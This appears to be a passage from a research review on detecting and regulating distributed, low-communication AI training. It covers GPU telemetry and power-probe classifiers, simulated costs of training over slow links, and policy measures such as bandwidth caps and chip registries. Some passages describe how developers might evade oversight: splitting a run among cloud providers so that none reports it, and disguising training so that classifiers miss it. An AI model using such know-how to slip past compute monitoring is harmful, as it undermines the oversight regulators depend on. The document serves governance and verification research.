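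The cost of independent measurement depends on where the workers are. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps between a data center and the outside world would be less than 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, compared with about 0.2 to 1.5 percent for taps on the links inside it. Cankaya expects verifiers to sample the internal traffic at random, because capturing all of it would be too demanding. When developers use low-communication training to combine distant sites, the workers communicate over the links that are cheaper to tap, but when all the workers are in one building, a verifier needs the more expensive internal taps to see the same communication.

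### Telemetry from the chips

A monitor can also look for training inside the worker, where infrequent synchronization does not change the inner steps. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) use telemetry, the measurements a chip reports about its own operation. Once per second, they read nine values from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and the data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine. The values contain no model parameters, training data or program code.

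From each 30-second window, the software calculates 166 features, such as the average power and how strongly the power pattern repeats over time. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then predicts whether the chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier labeled 98.2 percent of the windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the others. Five-second windows gave almost the same accuracy.

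At that false-alarm rate, a provider with 10,000 chips that are not training would see about 300 flagged at any moment, if its workloads resembled those in the study. The provider can lower this number by requiring stronger evidence, but it would then miss more training. A regulator looking for secret runs might instead accept more false alarms to miss fewer runs. Combining many windows should also help, but only if the errors are not concentrated in particular services. The data did not include services used by many people at once or ordinary data processing, so the rate in a commercial cloud could be quite different.

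The classifier generalized well to unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it without recordings from one GPU model, its accuracy on that model was at least 99.4 percent in tests that excluded disguised workloads. Training it on a single GPU model and testing it on another worked less well, especially from consumer chips to data-center chips. A regulator would therefore want to train the classifier on examples from several kinds of hardware.

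The method relies on a physical difference between training and inference that does not depend on how often workers communicate. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. A DiLoCo worker performs both passes at every inner step. In OpenDiLoCo, the classifier might have labeled a chip idle during the five-minute exchange, but the preceding hour would have contained well over a hundred windows of ordinary training.

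That is a prediction, however, because the recordings do not appear to include DiLoCo or local SGD. They include 72 runs of conventional data-parallel training and 152 in which the chips split the parameters of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each run used a single machine with up to eight GPUs, so none involved communication between machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across several machines to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication, but that argument is weaker for low-communication methods than the one based on energy. The classifier also uses timing features, and a different pattern of pauses could change some of them even though the computation stays the same.

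### Power measured from outside

Telemetry has the same weakness as self-reported traffic counters if the operator can alter the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume hardware that prevents this by protecting the counters and signing messages to the verifier. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid relying on the chip's own reports by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. The probe, which the verifier can own, detects the current's magnetic field.

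The dataset contained 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. The probe took about ten million measurements per second. At that rate, a random forest sorted recordings into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. Always guessing training would have been right 55 percent of the time. The useful information was mostly at much lower frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95 percent at one-256th of the full rate.

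Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update at the end of each step, which inference doesn't have. During the update, the chip spends most of its time moving parameters through memory, so it draws less power than in the forward and backward passes, and the current has a different frequency pattern. In DiLoCo, every inner step still ends with an AdamW update, so this signal is promising for detecting low-communication training.

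Gargiulo and Kulp did not test infrequent synchronization either, because they used a single GPU and had no second worker to exchange updates with. The nearest case in their data is gradient accumulation, in which the GPU processes several portions of a batch before each update. They chose the number of portions so that every five-second training recording contained at least one full update. DiLoCo differs because it delays the exchange between workers, not the updates within each worker.

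Large runs may require longer recordings than the experiment did. If a step takes 10 or 30 seconds, many five-second recordings would contain no update. Production inference could also look different, since the inference recordings covered only prompt processing, not the token-by-token generation of answers. The models had 4 to 21 billion parameters, and all measurements came from one device, so accuracy on other chips is unknown.

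Both classifiers detected most attempts to disguise training, but their detection rate could fall below half in the hardest cases, where the disguise was new to them.

The two methods suit different observers. A cloud provider can collect telemetry from its machines without physically modifying them, as long as customers cannot alter the readings. An outside verifier could use current probes, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that this requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site. An observer who sees only internet traffic can use neither method and still depends on the exchanges between workers.

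Even a perfect classifier of this kind would identify training only on one chip or in one machine, while a reporting rule applies to a run's total computation. Rahman and Tajdari point out that finding runs split across several cloud providers depends on each provider recognizing its own share. To add the shares together, the providers would still need evidence linking those shares to the same run, such as customer records or traffic between the sites.

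## What simulations and policy studies conclude at larger scale

Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet whose developers have published a report, used about 5 × 10^23 operations. The EU AI Act sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, about 20 times as many, and California's SB 53 applies above 10^26. No developer has reported a run over slow links at either scale, so conclusions about such runs rest on simulation and argument.

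### A simulator of training efficiency

The most detailed estimates come from Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI. The simulator converts the operations that scattered chips perform into the smaller number that a centralized run would need for the same progress:

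equivalent compute = operations performed × η

The efficiency η is the product of up to four factors, each between 0 and 1:

- The factor for the synchronization interval is 1 − α log₁₀(H), where α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so an interval of 50 steps gives 0.91.
- The factor for compression is 0.99 at a compression ratio of 150, a value Rahman took from Covenant-72B.
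- The factor for divergence reflects the loss from averaging workers that have moved toward different solutions. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90.
- The factor for compressed activations applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and send one another compressed intermediate results. With eight pipeline stages, a conservative value is 0.56.

Divergence lowers η the most. If the first three factors are 0.91, 0.99 and 0.41, and each site holds a whole copy of the model, η is 0.37 and the run needs 2.7 times as many operations as a centralized one. Exchanging uncompressed updates would reduce the number of operations by only 1 percent.

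The simulator also adjusts for model size. A small site has only enough memory for a small model, so a very long run trains that model on far more text than the usual rule of thumb recommends. The simulator therefore multiplies the equivalent compute by another factor, χ, to estimate how much centralized compute would produce an equally good model if it were split well between model size and training text. Rahman considers this penalty too harsh in moderate cases, because developers often choose to train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to use.

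The estimates also depend on how long a developer is willing to train. At some point, a rival who starts later with better chips, better software and more money will finish first. Rahman uses a formula from earlier work at Epoch AI for the longest sensible run:

T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. Current growth rates give about 4.5 months. Rahman assumes much slower growth under an international agreement, which gives 740 days. A developer with 4.5 months would need more than five times as much hardware as one with 740 days to perform the same number of operations, not counting any extra loss from divergence.

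### What bandwidth does to the cost

The next table gives Rahman's estimates of the cheapest hardware with which many small sites could reach 10^25 operations of equivalent compute within the 740 days.

| Connection speed | Efficiency η | Compute after the adjustment for model size | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 0.82 | 5.7 × 10^24 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 0.54 | 4.5 × 10^24 | $18.6 million |
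| 100 Mbit/s | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 0.15 | 6.2 × 10^24 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 0.42 | 9.5 × 10^24 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 megabits per second, distributed training costs about three times as much as centralized training. Network latency hardly matters, because each exchange takes far longer than a signal's round trip.

The cost jumps at 10 megabits per second mainly because the chips spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Rahman's figures imply that each chip does about a hundredth of the work it would do at 100 megabits per second, and the simulated developer compensates by buying about 90 times as much hardware. Learning is more efficient at 10 megabits per second than at 30 or 100, probably because the workers in that scenario exchange updates every few steps and have little time to drift apart.

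The runs in the table would not produce equally good models. Per unit of adjusted compute, the slowest connection costs about 130 times as much as the fastest. Comparing hardware prices alone gives a factor of more than 200.

Hardware costs also rise much faster than compute. At 100 megabits per second, going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations raises them from $31 million to $3.8 billion, while adjusted compute only triples. Rahman nevertheless concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed every compute threshold now in law or under discussion without running a site large enough to require registration.

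### How far the estimates reach

Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 workers. The estimates extrapolate these factors by 10 to 300 times in model size and up to 250 times in the number of workers. The divergence factor is therefore least certain at the scale where it matters most. The lowest estimated total efficiency is 0.15, with several hundred workers, which means 6.6 times as much computation as a centralized run. In its survey, Epoch AI estimated a similar increase only at 10,000 workers, although both estimates draw on the scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues.

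Rahman treats Covenant-72B as a successful test of the simulator and therefore raised the simulator's default compression ratio from 16 to 150. This test is weaker than it looks because no uncompressed version of the model was trained on the same data, so Covenant-72B's scores cannot show that compression reduced training efficiency by only 1 percent. Still, a compression factor of 0.80 instead of 0.99 would raise the required computation by only about a quarter, which would not change the overall conclusion.

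Three other assumptions favor the developer: unlimited fresh text, a willingness to train for two years, and workers that all finish on time. However, Rahman describes most of the extrapolations as pessimistic and does not account for future improvements in the methods. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass existing compute thresholds but much less confident of the exact figures above 10^26 operations.

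### Will large runs become harder to see?

A year before the simulator appeared, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) predicted in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that low-communication methods would make training harder to detect. They distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several sites, from decentralized training, in which a community contributes the chips and no central body is in charge. Regulators may find nobody they can order to stop a decentralized run.

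For monitoring, Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about compute structuring, in which a customer divides one large run among several cloud providers so that no provider sees enough to report it. The term comes from splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Data parallelism allows a run to be divided this way, and infrequent synchronization makes it practical over ordinary connections. Providers might notice from the amount of data a group of machines exchanges and the addresses it contacts. Kryś and colleagues think this will be hard unless providers share information, and they find that customer checks and workload monitoring are developing too slowly.

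Better classification alone would not solve this, because a provider that recognizes one worker's traffic as training still does not learn the size of the whole run.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on computing power to remain relevant, because the new methods change where developers can use chips without reducing how many they need, and the companies with the most chips can adopt the same methods. They suggest that the controls also cover memory bandwidth and the networking equipment inside machines.

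In the 2025 Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about lost oversight overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centers that could supply enough computing power for a frontier model, even if they spread the work across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already record how much computing power their customers use, and a program for sharing these records could expose a training run split among several providers. According to the article, secret sites would still be large, and connecting them would require conspicuous fiber-optic construction.

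The argument about fiber is the weakest part of this case because Rahman's simulated sites use ordinary internet connections, though it holds for training that synchronizes at every step. The argument about ownership is stronger because few organizations can spend the $3.8 billion that Rahman estimates for chips, and a purchase that large is hard to hide in a market economy.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are considering training runs of different sizes. Heim and Pilz are concerned with the frontier, which they expect to need ever more computation. Rahman examines fixed legal thresholds, which fall further behind the frontier each year. Many organizations could afford a run of 10^25 operations at $31 million, so a short list of technology giants would not cover everyone who could attempt one. Epoch AI also notes that many monitoring proposals assume training over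 the internet will stay far behind the frontier.

### The dispute over bandwidth limits

Researchers disagree most about whether limiting the bandwidth between chips would help. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that such limits would not delay frontier training much, because Streaming DiLoCo performs comparably to ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Rahman also rejects the limits, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin, whose prototype detected a DiLoCo run, call them promising.

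Rahman considers a cap on internet connections, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit on connections between machines inside a data center that its operator has declared. To slow down undeclared sites that could be anywhere, a government would also have to slow household broadband, which Rahman calls politically unacceptable. A limit inside a declared data center leaves everyone else's connection alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that Rahman asks whether chips with only internet-speed connections can safely go unmonitored, while they ask what happens when a monitor restricts links far below their normal speed.

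MIRI's draft agreement prompted Rahman's question. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the draft requires registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Machines count as one cluster if they share a site, work together over a network, or have links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second between them. The drafters chose that speed because it is slower than the connections AI developers normally use and faster than almost any home connection. Rahman's estimates imply that a slow connection does not prove that chips are harmless.

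*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 possible control mechanisms. It describes a proposal to cap traffic leaving a fixed group of chips at one gigabyte per second. The proposal grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

| Source | Links | Speed | Role of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Between machines | 25 Gbit/s in total | Part of the definition of a cluster |
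| Proposal described by Ansari | From a fixed group of chips to the outside | 8 Gbit/s | Cap |
| Rahman | From a small site to the internet | 100 Mbit/s | Speed assumed in the main scenario |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Between machines in a monitored data center | 1 to 10 Mbit/s | Cap or alert level |

A cap of 8 gigabits per second would do little against DiLoCo. Rahman estimates that even a connection of 1 gigabit per second raises the computation needed by only about a fifth. Rahman writes that a fixed-group mechanism of this kind, which current chips lack, would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but the cap would have to be much lower to do that.

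At 10 megabits per second, however, Rahman's simulation results support the case for interconnect limits, because training there costs well over 200 times as much as centralized training. Scher and Thiergart, who proposed such limits in 2024, aimed to deter large runs by making them take about 100 times as long, not to make them impossible. If extra hardware and extra time are roughly interchangeable, the simulated penalty exceeds that goal.

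The match is not exact because Rahman's sites are small, while a monitored group might contain 72 or 128 chips. A run needs fewer groups when each one is larger, so their updates diverge less. In the earlier example with 70 billion parameters and eight workers, each worker sends an average of 61 megabytes per second under Streaming DiLoCo. A 10-megabit link would slow that run by a factor of about 50, and a 1-megabit link by about 500. Stronger compression would reduce both penalties, so whether the limit deters anyone could depend on whether it is set at 1 or 10 megabits.

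The same arithmetic counters the argument in *Toward a Global Regime*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that, for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, ordinary training needs roughly 100,000 times as much traffic between groups as inference does. If training traffic were cut by a factor of 100, training would fit under a limit set just below its old requirement, but it would still need about 1,000 times the traffic allowed by a limit set just above the needs of inference.

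Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had calculated a bandwidth limit that would stop frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing. The simulator and the prototype, published in May and July, partly show what limit would stop frontier training, but neither measures how such limits would affect legitimate scientific computing. Ansari rates limits built into chips as speculative. Limits in the surrounding network are closer to use, though Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that an operator might find channels the limiter does not cover and that better training methods could bring traffic below the limit.

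### Measures that do not rely on traffic

Rahman is even more skeptical about monitoring internet traffic than about capping it. Most of the traffic is encrypted, so an observer can see only its volume and route, and the volume from a small site would fit within an average American household connection. Rahman thinks more research is needed to determine whether such detection is feasible.

The following ratings are Rahman's judgments, not test results.

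| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

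A chip registry records who owns each advanced chip and when it changes hands. Inefficient training makes this measure stronger, because a developer whose run needs three times as many chips has to obtain them all. Ansari considers a registry achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made the relevant classes of chip in 2023. The registry could also check where chips are. A server at a known location sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that the server network would cost less than $1 million over several years, but many chips already in use lack the firmware this check requires.

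Whistleblowing also becomes more likely at larger scale, because a run spread over hundreds of sites needs many people to buy, install and repair the machines, and any of them might report it. Rahman points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program as a model, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Such a program needs no new technology, but it can do little to expose another government's secret project.

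Inspectors can look for evidence that one site is connected to others, which a classifier on a single machine cannot provide. Ansari rates physical inspections as usable today, but they take a lot of labor and cannot monitor a site continuously. Rahman adds that inspectors should visit suspected sites at the same time, because some asynchronous methods keep training when a worker disappears.

The memory rule redefines a cluster so that a site must register if it exceeds 16 H100 chips in either computing power or accelerator memory. A developer who stays below both limits has to train a smaller model or divide one model among sites, and both waste computation. Rahman estimates that the rule would raise the cost of a run of 10^25 operations by about 50 percent and require about five times as many sites for the same quality. In an April post summarizing the research before publication, MIRI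 said the cost would nearly double.

Other work at the institute focuses on the data center, where a verifier has more access. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes chip telemetry and a device that records encrypted fingerprints of everything entering or leaving a facility. Kryś co-authored the proposal for the device. An auditor can use its record to test whether the declared work accounts for the data, which isn't possible with a traffic counter.

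### What remains in dispute

The same training method can look detectable to Sarbakysh and Moskvin and nearly invisible to Rahman because their analyses use different boundaries and speeds. How many chips would stay outside any monitored facility is a separate question. MIRI's post predicts that governments would find a very large share of chips at the start of an agreement and that a secret network would be highly unlikely to survive. Rahman is more cautious. He recommends combining the measures but concedes that none alone would defeat a determined state, and that older, untracked chips could supplement registered ones.

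The effect of reinforcement learning is also unsettled. According to Kryś and colleagues, it can involve 1,000 forward passes for every backward pass, compared with one for one in pretraining, so updates are much rarer. Transformer's otherwise reassuring article says this could remove the need for the large sites and fast links that make training easy to track. Rahman leaves reinforcement learning out because pretraining is harder to distribute, so the simulator does not estimate how much traffic a run dominated by reinforcement learning would produce.

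No direct reply to Rahman's estimates appears to have been published by October 2026. The closest later comment is in *Beyond Training* (2026), which goes further than Rahman by claiming that low-communication algorithms can make each machine's computing and bandwidth profile indistinguishable from that of work unrelated to AI. For bandwidth at an internet link, this is close to Rahman's view. But the single-machine tests of telemetry and power measurements suggest that the computation can still be distinguished, because DiLoCo leaves a worker's inner steps unchanged.
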